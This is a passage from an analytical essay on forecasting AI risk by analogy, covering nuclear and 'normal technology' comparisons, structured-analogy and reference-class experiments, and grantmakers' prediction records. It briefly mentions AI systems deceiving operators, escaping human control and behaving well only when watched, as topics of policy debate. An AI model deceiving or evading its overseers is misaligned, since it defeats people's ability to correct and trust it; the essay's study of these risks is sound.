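Critics also say that Hiroshima gave governments a common view of the danger, and that nothing has yet done the same for AI. But RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* calls the story that the shock convinced world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading "too simple", and the dates support this. Governments failed to agree on the Baruch Plan soon after Hiroshima, founded the IAEA only in 1957 and opened the NPT for signature in 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could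 destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. If so, an agreement on AI may not require an event like Hiroshima, but it does require rivals who see an advantage in mutual restraint. Boudreaux and colleagues think the major powers do not yet have such a shared understanding.

The case for copying the IAEA is therefore weak, and many of the writers Hatz reviews oppose copying any single institution. The case for a narrower scheme to inspect large stocks of chips is stronger, because it preserves the feature that made nuclear inspections possible. Its impact would still depend on how much damage people could do with models that need few chips, which we can't learn from nuclear history.

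In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) recommends different governance models for different kinds of AI. If AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that people can monitor, international rules like those for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses minimal risks, governance like that of the internet may be enough. If it is both accessible and very dangerous, the governance of genetic engineering may be a better model, and people should be cautious about copying the rules for encryption.

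Vermeer's approach is more useful than asking which technology AI resembles overall, because he states which features matter. But one model can belong in two of his categories. If it is expensive to train and cheap to copy, the nuclear rules would suit its training and the genetic-engineering rules would suit it after release. And people who disagree about whether AI poses minimal or serious risks will still disagree about which rules to choose.

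### Normal technology and its critics

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor place AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. These change society only after people have built products with them, adopted the products and reorganised their work, which usually takes decades. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

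If AI spreads slowly, people will have time to notice problems and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies may compete by neglecting safety, but point out that meatpackers, steamboat operators and early airlines did the same until regulation made them bear the cost. Leaving aside military AI, they think AI should be compared to nuclear power stations rather than nuclear bombs, because an accident at a power station mainly harms the country that runs it, and countries never raced to build power stations as they raced to build bombs. They also want most defences to be outside the AI model. To stop fraudulent emails written with AI, for example, they would rely on better filters instead of trying to make a model that nobody can misuse.

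The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply by forecasters who expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and eventually far surpass people. They argue that the speed of change depends on the most aggressive users, not on cautious hospitals and courts. They cite a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and another in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They add that AI companies can immediately use each new system to develop the next.

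These figures don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's. A lawyer who consults a chatbot once a month counts as a user but adds almost nothing to the hours worked with AI. Both sides could be right about adoption and still disagree about whether people could control the most capable systems.

The AI Futures Project compares AI safety to an organisation's security. Good passwords and filters stop ordinary criminals, but they won't stop a foreign intelligence service. Against such an opponent, an organisation also has to know that its own staff are not working for the other side. The equivalent for AI is alignment, which means making sure that systems don't pursue aims their developers never intended. The comparison makes clear why outside defences might fail against a much more capable system, but it can't show whether anyone will build one.

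Evidence of slow adoption does not settle whether AI is comparable to earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and both sides expect the effects to be gradual at first. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could cite average economic growth and unemployment below 5% as consistent with their view that AI is a normal technology. But someone who expects upheaval only after AI has taken over most AI research would also expect an ordinary economy before then. Because these figures are about equally likely on both views, they should barely change anyone's mind about which is right.

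The choice of reference class also decides part of the question in advance. Past general-purpose technologies such as electricity never deceived their operators or escaped human control, so their rate of escape is zero whatever AI turns out to do. A class of machines more capable than people has no past members and therefore no base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem, which is why they don't want policy-makers to rely on estimated probabilities of catastrophe.

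The AI Futures Project answers with the example of COVID-19. In March 2020 some people extrapolated the growth in cases, while others expected less harm because very bad outcomes are rare. The first group was right. The AI Futures Project concedes that one could also pick a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The COVID-19 example shows that a danger can be real when the evidence is incomplete, but not how often that happens.

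### Whether safety work can wait

People can easily choose a comparison that suits what they already believe. A 2023 review by Matthijs Maas, which Hatz cites, lists fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain among analogies for AI. Someone who compares AI to fire may expect to learn from small accidents, while someone who compares it to aliens may want a plan before first contact. Matthew Barnett's *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* objects that people often treat such comparisons as arguments when they are only illustrations.

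The comparisons are more useful if we ask what each would imply about the timing of safety work:

| If AI is like | How harm would arrive | When people would need to do the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Over decades, as people adopt it | Mostly after deployment |
| Nuclear power | In occasional accidents, mostly local | Before each plant opens and after each accident |
| The early internet | Quickly, but people can repair most of it | Much of it after deployment |
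| Nuclear weapons | Suddenly and on a vast scale | Before rivals acquire them |
| An agent far more capable than people | Possibly once, with no recovery | Almost all before deployment |

What these comparisons imply depends mainly on how fast harm would spread and whether people could recover from it, which can differ from one kind of AI harm to another. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, so the slow spread of electricity is not evidence that misuse would spread slowly. They compare misuse to attacks on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders eventually improved operating systems, issued fixes faster and paid people to report flaws. This worked because people could still make repairs after the attacks, which would not be true of every attack, least of all one with a biological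 weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want some defences in place now, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The choice of class can also reverse the effect of a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is normal, it would make matters worse, because many products would depend on the same model and share its flaws. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a restriction lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if AI is abnormal and raises it by 1 point if AI is normal. With p as the probability that AI is abnormal, the expected reduction in risk is

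2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 percentage points.

The restriction helps on average only if p is more than one third. A funder who puts p at 40% should support it, and one who puts p at 30% should oppose it, even if they agree about everything else.

Classifying AI as a normal or abnormal technology doesn't by itself determine policy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* treats AI as abnormal and still argues that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. That conclusion also requires a premise about what rivals will do.

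The AI Futures Project thinks some early work is worthwhile even if the danger is many decades away. Its examples are antibiotic resistance, government debt, climate change and expensive housing, all problems that people now wish they had tackled sooner. The list is one-sided, but it shows that a distant danger isn't by itself a reason to wait.

Both sides support incident reporting, transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, so the value of the funder's reporting standard depends much less on the choice of reference class than the value of the test for models that behave well only when watched. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an important but ordinary engineering problem, whereas on the opposing view a failure to detect it could be fatal. The standard's lower sensitivity is an advantage only if reporting prevents serious harm, and the two sides' agreement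 that reporting would help doesn't show how much it would help.

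## Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Analogies to electricity and nuclear weapons suggest very different times for doing AI safety work, and neither comes with a record of how often such analogies turn out right. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have studied more generally whether people predict better when they reason from similar cases. They mostly use events whose outcomes they know or will soon learn, so they can count how often each method is right.

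### Irrelevant similarities and vivid cases

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave 42 political science students an invented international crisis and asked them how to resolve it. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he reports that irrelevant similarities between the crisis and historical events influenced their recommendations. He also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when a player's description contained an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

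These groups were small, but coaches judge players for a living, so expertise may not protect much against this effect. If a proposal for AI incident reports borrows the forms and vocabulary of aviation, a funder may rate it more highly for that reason alone.

A single vivid case can also outweigh statistics. Collins's *The outside view* describes an experiment in which Freymuth and Ronan (2004) asked people to choose between treatments for a fictitious disease. When a treatment with a 90% success rate came with a story about a patient who did well, 90% of people chose it, but only 39% did when the patient in the story did badly. For a treatment with a 30% success rate, the figures were 78% and 7%.

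The cases people remember are also often unusual. In the experiments in *The least likely of times* (2005), some people were asked to recall any instance of an event and others an atypical one. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only those asked for any instance then made extreme forecasts about similar future events. Reminding people that what they remember is probably unusual may therefore help. However, these forecasts concerned only people's own feelings.

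### The structured analogies procedure

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure that should prevent some of these mistakes. In a 2004 working paper with the same title, they suspect that people usually look for one case that supports their forecast and then stop. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, it relied on a comparison with the British port of Milford Haven. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

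The procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target, if possible with a list of outcomes it could have.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes.
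5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

One expert, for example, had to predict the result of a hostile bid for a telecommunications company. The expert recalled a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3), and each pointed to a different outcome. The bank takeover had the highest rating, so the forecast was that the bid would succeed at about the price offered.

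The administrator makes the forecast because Green and Armstrong assume that experts have useful knowledge but don't process complex information reliably. Their results offer some support for this assumption. After listing their cases, the experts also made their own forecasts, and 42% of these were right, compared with 46% for the rule. In the 22 instances where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own cases, the experts were right 25% of the time and the rule 45%.

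### The test on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong sent experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary, with three to six possible outcomes for each. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile telecoms takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists' occupation of a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
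| Athletes' pay demand | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Investment in new factories | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Proposal to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Water dispute between countries | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Experts using unaided judgement did hardly better than chance. The procedure outperformed them in seven of the eight conflicts, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. But it was still wrong more often than right, so a funder who obtained a forecast this way should give it slightly less than even odds of being right.

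Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. The procedure also took more work and drew fewer replies, so the people who completed it may have been more knowledgeable or more patient than the others.

When experts who were asked for similar cases couldn't think of any, Green and Armstrong counted their forecasts, 44 in all, as unaided. They thought this favoured unaided judgement, because these forecasts were somewhat more accurate than the other unaided ones. But it also meant that the procedure's forecasts came only from experts who knew of a similar case. In the water dispute, where the procedure had its largest advantage, all eight unaided forecasts came from experts who had tried and failed to think of one, as did all the unaided forecasts in the takeover.

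For the other six conflicts, the published figures allow a fairer comparison between everyone who was told to use analogies and everyone who was not. The first group was right about 43% of the time and the second about 32%. This advantage of 11 percentage points is a little smaller than the original 14, but it suggests that the procedure helps.

The procedure's accuracy also depends on the rule in step 5. Green and Armstrong tried four other rules, which used all the cases instead of only the most similar one, and these were right 39–40% of the time. One of them chose the outcome with the highest total similarity, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for choosing actions adds up weighted results. Green and Armstrong had chosen their own rule before the test, so hindsight did not influence the choice. With the other rules, the procedure's advantage over unaided judgement is about half as large.

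### Experts with direct experience

The procedure worked best for experts who recalled at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Their forecasts were right 60% of the time, compared with 39% for other experts who used it. This difference alone doesn't show that an administrator should press every expert for a second case.

But nobody assigned these experts to know two similar cases, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Someone who has worked on several takeovers probably also knows what shareholders want and how boards behave. Such an expert may foresee the outcome first and then recall cases that ended the same way. The rule would then return the prediction the expert had already made. To find out whether a second case helps, researchers would have to give extra cases to experts chosen at random.

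There were also only 23 forecasts in the group, so a success rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 80%. General experience didn't help. Experts with five or more years as conflict specialists made 21% fewer errors than chance, while those with less experience made 26% fewer.

Self-selection matters less if the goal is only to decide whose forecasts to trust, because an administrator can ask experts what they remember and rely on those with the most relevant experience. This would help predict how companies will respond to a reporting standard, since some people have run such schemes in other industries. It would help less with forecasting an AI catastrophe, because nobody has direct experience of anything close to one.

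### Role-playing

In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) also tested simulated interaction, in which people play the parties to a conflict and the decision they reach becomes the forecast. Students using this method were right in 62% of their 105 forecasts, compared with 45% for structured analogies and about a third for game theorists. The figure for structured analogies probably rests on many of the same responses as Green and Armstrong's 46%, so it doesn't independently confirm that result.

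The result surprised experts, who had expected other experts to do better than students regardless of the method. Role-playing may work well because a person thinking alone finds it hard to imagine how each side will respond to the other. The funder could try it cheaply before paying for the reporting standard. Some players could represent AI companies and decide which incidents to report, while others act as the regulator. The exercise would be less useful for predicting the behaviour of an unfamiliar AI system, because the players wouldn't know how to act its part.

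### Forecasting the results of government programmes

Government programmes are closer than strikes and takeovers to what a funder of safety work has to judge. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts five questions about two programmes in a European Union country. One programme gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. The experts had to predict, for example, what share of eligible students would buy a laptop (87% did) and how long it would take half of them to join (three and a half weeks).

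Twenty experts used unaided judgement, and another twenty used a simpler form of structured analogies in which they made the final forecast themselves. Ten took part in a Delphi survey, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The remaining five discussed similar cases until they agreed.

| Method | Experts | Average error, as a share of the true value | Improvement on unaided judgement |
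|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 20 | 95.0% | |
| Simplified structured analogies | 20 | 87.0% | 8.4% |
| Delphi survey | 10 | 69.4% | 27.0% |
| Discussion group | 5 | 43.3% | 54.4% |

The 8.4% improvement from analogies depends on a single question, the one about the number of weeks. Without it, the average error would be about 65% for unaided judgement and 72% for analogies. On that question, the less expert half of the unaided group was off by 12 weeks on average and the more expert half by two, so a few wild guesses may explain the whole improvement. The experiment was also a weak test of analogies because the experts recalled only about one similar case each.

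The discussion group's result is more impressive, but it comes from one group of five highly expert people. They also used analogies, so we can't tell whether the discussion, the expertise or the pooled cases made the difference. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration. Their experts got 44% of forecasts right when they worked alone and 42% when they worked with others. Green and Armstrong had let their experts collaborate however they liked, whereas Nikolopoulos and colleagues provided a facilitator.

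A doctoral thesis from the University of Manchester, *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies* (2011), gives another reason to doubt that recalling more cases helps. Experts predicted the results of policies considerably better than non-experts, and giving the experts more support improved their forecasts. But neither their level of experience nor the number of cases they recalled seemed to affect accuracy. The experts' forecasts were about as good as governments' forecasts.

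### Investors and film studios

A forecaster can collect a reference class instead of asking for two or three cases. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investors and found that a reference class worked better than a few cases the investors knew well.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same exercise. A group of investors worked through the future of one of their investments step by step and expected a median return of about 50%. They then filled in a table about similar investments and saw that their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The article calls the outside view more accurate but doesn't report what the investment earned. The exercise does show that people can have relevant knowledge and not use it until someone asks them for it.

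Lovallo and colleagues also predicted film revenues with a method that weights the films in a reference class by their similarity to the new film. It did better than regression models, which fit a formula to past films. *Assessing Box Office Performance* (2014) describes a method that uses only the script and the estimated budget, which a studio has before it makes a film. The method predicts revenue from similarities between scripts in genre, content and wording. Its mean squared error was 29% lower than that of the benchmark methods, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller.

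Film researchers can try several sets of similarity weights, predict the revenues of films they left out of the calculation, and keep the weights that predict best. The funder's choice between reporting and testing depended on whether aviation deserved a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. The funder could settle this in the same way if it had the results of a few hundred earlier AI safety projects, but it doesn't.

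Even people with plenty of data may not use it. McKinsey Quarterly asked the head of a major film studio how many similar films he typically used to forecast revenue. He said he used one and had never used more than two.

### Training forecasters to use comparison classes

The best experimental evidence on teaching people to forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of these tournaments. Each year, forecasters answered questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to training or no training.

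The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6–11%. A forecaster who would have scored 0.20 without training would score between about 0.18 and 0.19 with it. The improvement is modest, but the training probably caused it, because forecasters were randomly assigned.

The training taught several skills, including how to start from the base rate in a comparison class (also called a reference class), average independent estimates and avoid common biases. In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues had the trained forecasters mark the principles behind their forecasts to find out which ones helped. Forecasts that people explained with comparison classes were more accurate than others.

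This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the training as a whole, because forecasters chose which principles to use. Better forecasters may simply have used comparison classes more often. The same analysis linked post-mortems, in which forecasters review their past forecasts, to worse scores, probably because people usually write post-mortems after getting something wrong.

The first year's results also make it hard to attribute all of the improvement to comparison classes. Scores improved by 10% in a group that learned about comparison classes and base rates, and by 11% in a group that learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. Chang and colleagues caution against concluding that the other principles played no role.

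A funder could reasonably spend an hour on such training, but these forecasters could usually find a useful reference class. To judge whether a government will fall by June, a forecaster can count how often similar governments have fallen. Someone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe must first decide what to count, and the tournaments did not test how well people do that when no class fits closely.

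### Decades, distant cases and effects

The tournaments lasted about nine months each, and the laptop programme produced its first results within weeks, but it may take decades to see whether safety work was worthwhile. Researchers who collected twenty-year forecasts today could not score them until 2046.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by disguising old cases, as Green and Armstrong did. For example, they could describe the dispute over combining DNA as it stood in 1974, change the names, and ask experts how many people such experiments would harm over the next forty years. But important cases are hard to disguise. Green and Armstrong had to discard eight responses because experts recognised the conflict, and far more people would recognise the early days of genetic engineering.

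Experts may also struggle to find close comparisons. When Green and Armstrong asked experts for similar cases, 44 of the 141 forecasts came from people who could think of none, even though most of the conflicts were familiar kinds, such as pay disputes and takeovers. With AI, experts might recall nothing or settle for a remote case. The rule in step 5 would still turn that remote case into a forecast, because it uses the highest-rated case even if the rating is only 2 out of 10. Nikolopoulos and colleagues found that experts whose cases had high similarity ratings were more accurate on average than those whose cases had middling ratings, which suggests that a forecast based on a remote case would deserve less trust.

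These experiments also scored predictions of what happened, whereas a funder wants to know what difference a project makes. In the laptop programme, an expert who predicted that 87% of eligible students would buy a laptop was exactly right. But if 80% would have bought one without the subsidy, the programme raised purchases by only 7 percentage points, and the expert might not have known that.

Researchers could test forecasts of impact against the results of randomised trials. Before a trial ended, experts would list similar programmes with measured effects and rate how similar each one was. An administrator would use the effects and ratings to derive a forecast to compare with the trial's result. Vivalt's collection of studies on development programmes could supply the cases. A large AI company could also run such a trial on incident reporting. It would choose at random which of its teams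 had to report faults, and experts would forecast how much less often those teams would repeat a fault. Within a year or so, the company would learn whether the experts could predict the effect on ordinary faults, but not on a catastrophe.

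## Forecasts later checked against outcomes

Experimenters can choose questions they can soon score, but people who build railways or give away money have to forecast whatever their decisions depend on. Some of them have later checked their forecasts against what happened. Their records cover thousands of real forecasts, though few were about the size of an effect and almost none were about a danger that had not yet appeared.

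### Reference class forecasting

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team of teachers and academics on a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long they expected the project to take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. He answered that about 40% had given up and the others had taken between seven and ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

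The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't used them in his estimate. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story from an article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. They blamed the "planning fallacy", people's habit of underestimating costs and delays because they take the inside view. In 1979, Kahneman and Amos Tversky had recommended that forecasters look at the whole spread of results in similar cases.

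Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this advice into a procedure called reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of completed projects, broad enough to give useful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Find out how far each project missed its forecast, and put the results in order.
3. Use this distribution to correct the forecast for the new project.

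Suppose a city estimates that a tram line will cost 100 million. Ten earlier lines cost 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 120% more than their estimates. A budget of 150 million would have been enough in eight of those cases, so a city willing to accept roughly one chance in five of an overrun should set aside 150 million. Adding the average overrun of 36% would give a budget of 136 million, which would have been enough in only six cases. To cover all ten, the city would need 220 million.

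Even the 150 million is a little optimistic, because it is based on only ten cases. If the new line is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all eleven, it has an 8 in 11 chance of staying within the budget, or 73% rather than 80%.

The procedure doesn't require anyone to foresee what will go wrong, which is useful because people seem to be bad at that, judging by Flyvbjerg's data. On average, railways cost 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more and roads 20% more, and cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Railways also attracted only about half the passengers that planners expected.

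Flyvbjerg argues that honest mistakes would average about zero and that forecasters would eventually learn from them. He therefore attributes the errors to optimism and to deliberate misrepresentation by people who want approval for their projects. Applicants for safety grants compete for money too, so a funder has some reason to expect both in their proposals.

Other researchers blame the complexity of large projects instead. A city can correct its tram budget without settling this dispute, as long as the cause of the earlier overruns still applies. But the cause matters to anyone who wants to apply the correction in another field. If tram projects overran because their promoters lied to win contracts, those overruns are weak evidence about a university team that already has its money.

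### How well the method has worked

In 2003 the British Treasury told officials to correct for optimism with data from past projects, and a year later the Treasury and the Department for Transport adopted Flyvbjerg's method for large transport schemes. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, cites Flyvbjerg's finding that planners must add 40% to the estimated cost of a railway to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to reduce the chance of an overrun to 10%.

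Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on the method and found generally favourable but mixed results. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method improved cost forecasts, especially those made before the design stage. Once there was a design, formulas fitted to past data did better. In Iceland, the road administration's existing forecasts were already good enough that it had little need for the method. A long study of one very expensive public project in Denmark found no improvement.

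Some of the favourable evidence is weak. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) report that the method forecast both cost and time better than the usual alternatives, but according to Cantarelli and colleagues the data came from one construction project. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park examined whether the British rule had achieved what its supporters promised, and found that British projects, which used reference classes, had more accurate estimates than American projects that relied on computer simulations of risk. This is encouraging, but the two countries also differ in how they plan, finance and build.

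More accurate forecasts do not always lead to better decisions. One study applied the method to 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank. It would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building, and overall it did not improve the economic results. This is because correcting every project in a class by the same percentage makes all the dams look worse without showing which of them are bad.

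Likewise, if the funder with two AI safety proposals halves the promised benefits of both, its expectations may be more realistic, but it still won't know which to choose. The method would help it choose only if the test and the reporting standard belonged to classes with different records.

Choosing the reference class is the main difficulty in practice as well as in philosophy. In a study of 52 projects, forecasts became more accurate when researchers matched projects on more of their properties, but each added property left fewer cases to compare and made the results less reliable. Some projects have no past cases of the same kind. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so one group of engineers recommends estimating the cost of one from other projects that were about as novel and complex.

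Flyvbjerg acknowledges that suitable cases are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. But he points out that most projects are new only to the people undertaking them. Much of the work in a safety project is also new only to the people doing it. Nobody has a record of preventing AI catastrophes, but many organisations have drafted standards, hired researchers and tried to persuade regulators.

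Forecasts of such ordinary tasks can help in judging impact when there is a deadline. Suppose the team with the AI test promises to finish in 18 months, and a company plans to release the model in 24 months. If comparable research projects ran late by the same percentages as the ten tram lines ran over budget, only six in ten projects planned for 18 months would finish within 24. To be about as sure of its deadline as the city was of its 150 million, the team would need to allow 27 months. Even a good test can't influence the decision to release that model if it arrives after the release.

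### Open Philanthropy's grant predictions

The record closest to the funder's own situation comes from Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety among many other causes. Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. A staff member who recommends a grant can attach predictions to it, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. After that date, the same person usually marks the prediction true or false.

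*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had scored 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for always saying 50%, so the predictions were only somewhat informative. Untrained first-year forecasters in the Good Judgment Project scored about 0.21, but on different questions, so the two groups are hard to compare.

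The Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the predictions came true. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and is 0.25 when half of the predictions come true, as almost exactly half did here. Prieto gives a resolution of 0.037, which leaves 0.004 for miscalibration:

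0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250.

Open Philanthropy's staff were therefore quite well calibrated, but their resolution was low compared with the possible maximum of 0.25. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting the predictions into two equal piles, "likely" and "unlikely", if 69% of the first pile and 31% of the second came true. Prieto notes that staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. They would probably need to gather more information about each grant to improve their resolution, and it isn't clear that this would be worth their time.

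Staff were clearly miscalibrated only at the top of the scale, where events they gave a probability above 90% happened slightly more than half the time. There were just eight such predictions, so presumably five came true. By Prieto's method of calculating uncertainty, five out of eight is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 83%. This is evidence that staff were overconfident when they felt almost certain, but too little to show by how much. These predictions were also the worst calibrated of ten groups, and the worst group will usually look bad partly by chance.

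Overconfidence of this kind is common and fairly easy to reduce. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, writes that without training, people may be right only 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. A few hours of practice on questions with known answers can help a good deal. Royal Dutch Shell trained its geologists on old files about possible drilling sites, with the results removed, and their forecasts of where they will find oil are now reportedly well calibrated. A safety funder could train its staff the same way on old grant files, at least to predict which projects will finish.

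Prieto's figures may also make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and may have given themselves the benefit of the doubt when the result was ambiguous. They also chose what to predict and could avoid hard questions. Of the predictions that had come due, 602 (45%) had no score of true or false, often because staff were waiting to see whether to renew the grant. If these unscored predictions were no better than always saying 50%, the overall Brier score would be about 0.232.

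About half of the predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13% were for four years or more. The longer forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Staff may have made long-range forecasts only about things that seemed easy to foresee, so this result doesn't show that forecasting further ahead is just as easy.

The most serious limitation for judging safety work is that the predictions were mostly about milestones, such as hiring staff or securing promises from companies, and a funder can predict milestones well but be wrong about impact. Suppose the funder gives an 80% chance that the reporting standard will be ready by December, and it is. That good forecast would not show whether incident reports reduce harm, or whether someone else would have written a similar standard.

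Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants. But it closed its fund for forecasting work in March 2026, and the 2022 review appears to be the latest it has published.

### Forecasts of lives saved

GiveWell, the charity evaluator, has published similar results for its own milestones in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Of the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had known outcomes. These forecasts were slightly too extreme in both directions. For example, events given an average probability of 17% happened 25% of the time. GiveWell and the organisations it funds also often underestimated how long things would take.

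Some of these forecasts were about what GiveWell would later believe. In January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that its best estimate of the value of a chlorine dispenser programme for drinking water would reach a certain level by April 2023. By April, it didn't have enough new data to update the estimate, so it couldn't score the forecast.

GiveWell has since begun to check its forecasts of impact, which is much rarer. *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* compares what GiveWell expected from two grants in Nigeria with what it now thinks they achieved. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes three more.

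| Grant | What GiveWell expected | What it later estimated | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for parents who have children vaccinated, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 deaths averted | Cost per child fell by half |
| Vitamin A supplements, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 deaths averted | Less deficiency, and more children would have had supplements anyway |
| Chlorine dispensers, Africa | A certain number of users | About a third as many | The charity's routine monitoring had shown far more use |
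| Bed nets, Democratic Republic of the Congo | A certain value for money | About the same | |
| Advice to the government on treating pneumonia, Tanzania | Better access to treatment | Access improved, but the cause is unclear | The government was already working on it |

The vaccination grant averted 1.8 times as many deaths as GiveWell had forecast, and the vitamin A grant about a fifth as many. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026), Alex Cohen, one of its programme directors, calls such estimates "pretty noisy". GiveWell chose its first grants to review partly for their size and their relevance to coming decisions, so we can't calculate a typical error from them. But it had reviewed the research and built a detailed model before making each grant, so an AI safety funder with much less evidence has little reason to expect its forecasts to be more accurate.

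A forecaster can predict milestones well and still misjudge impact, as the vitamin A grant illustrates. Surveys found that many children received supplements after the charity arrived, although GiveWell has some doubts about how the charity conducted the surveys. A prediction of high coverage could therefore have come true even though the grant had only a fifth of the expected impact. GiveWell overestimated the impact partly because it underestimated how many children would have received supplements without the grant.

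With the chlorine dispensers, the error was in a number that someone could have counted. It came to light only because a separate study in Kenya found much less chlorine in use than the charity had reported. GiveWell and the charity then commissioned independent surveys elsewhere. This is a good reason not to let the recipients of safety grants score their own results. An AI company might record that every team has a reporting procedure, while an outsider who interviewed the engineers might find that few of them use it.

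The grant most like the reporting standard is the one in Tanzania, where GiveWell paid an organisation to advise the government. The share of health facilities that stocked the recommended drug for pneumonia rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government had been working towards this before the advisers came, so the rise may have had little to do with them. GiveWell found that stocks of medicines the grant did not target had grown more slowly. This is some evidence that the advice helped, though the government may have favoured the pneumonia drug anyway.

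A funder could make the same kind of comparison after a reporting standard took effect. If companies began to report incidents but made no similar progress on safety practices outside the standard, this would suggest that the standard had changed their behaviour, but it would not show that the reports made AI safer.

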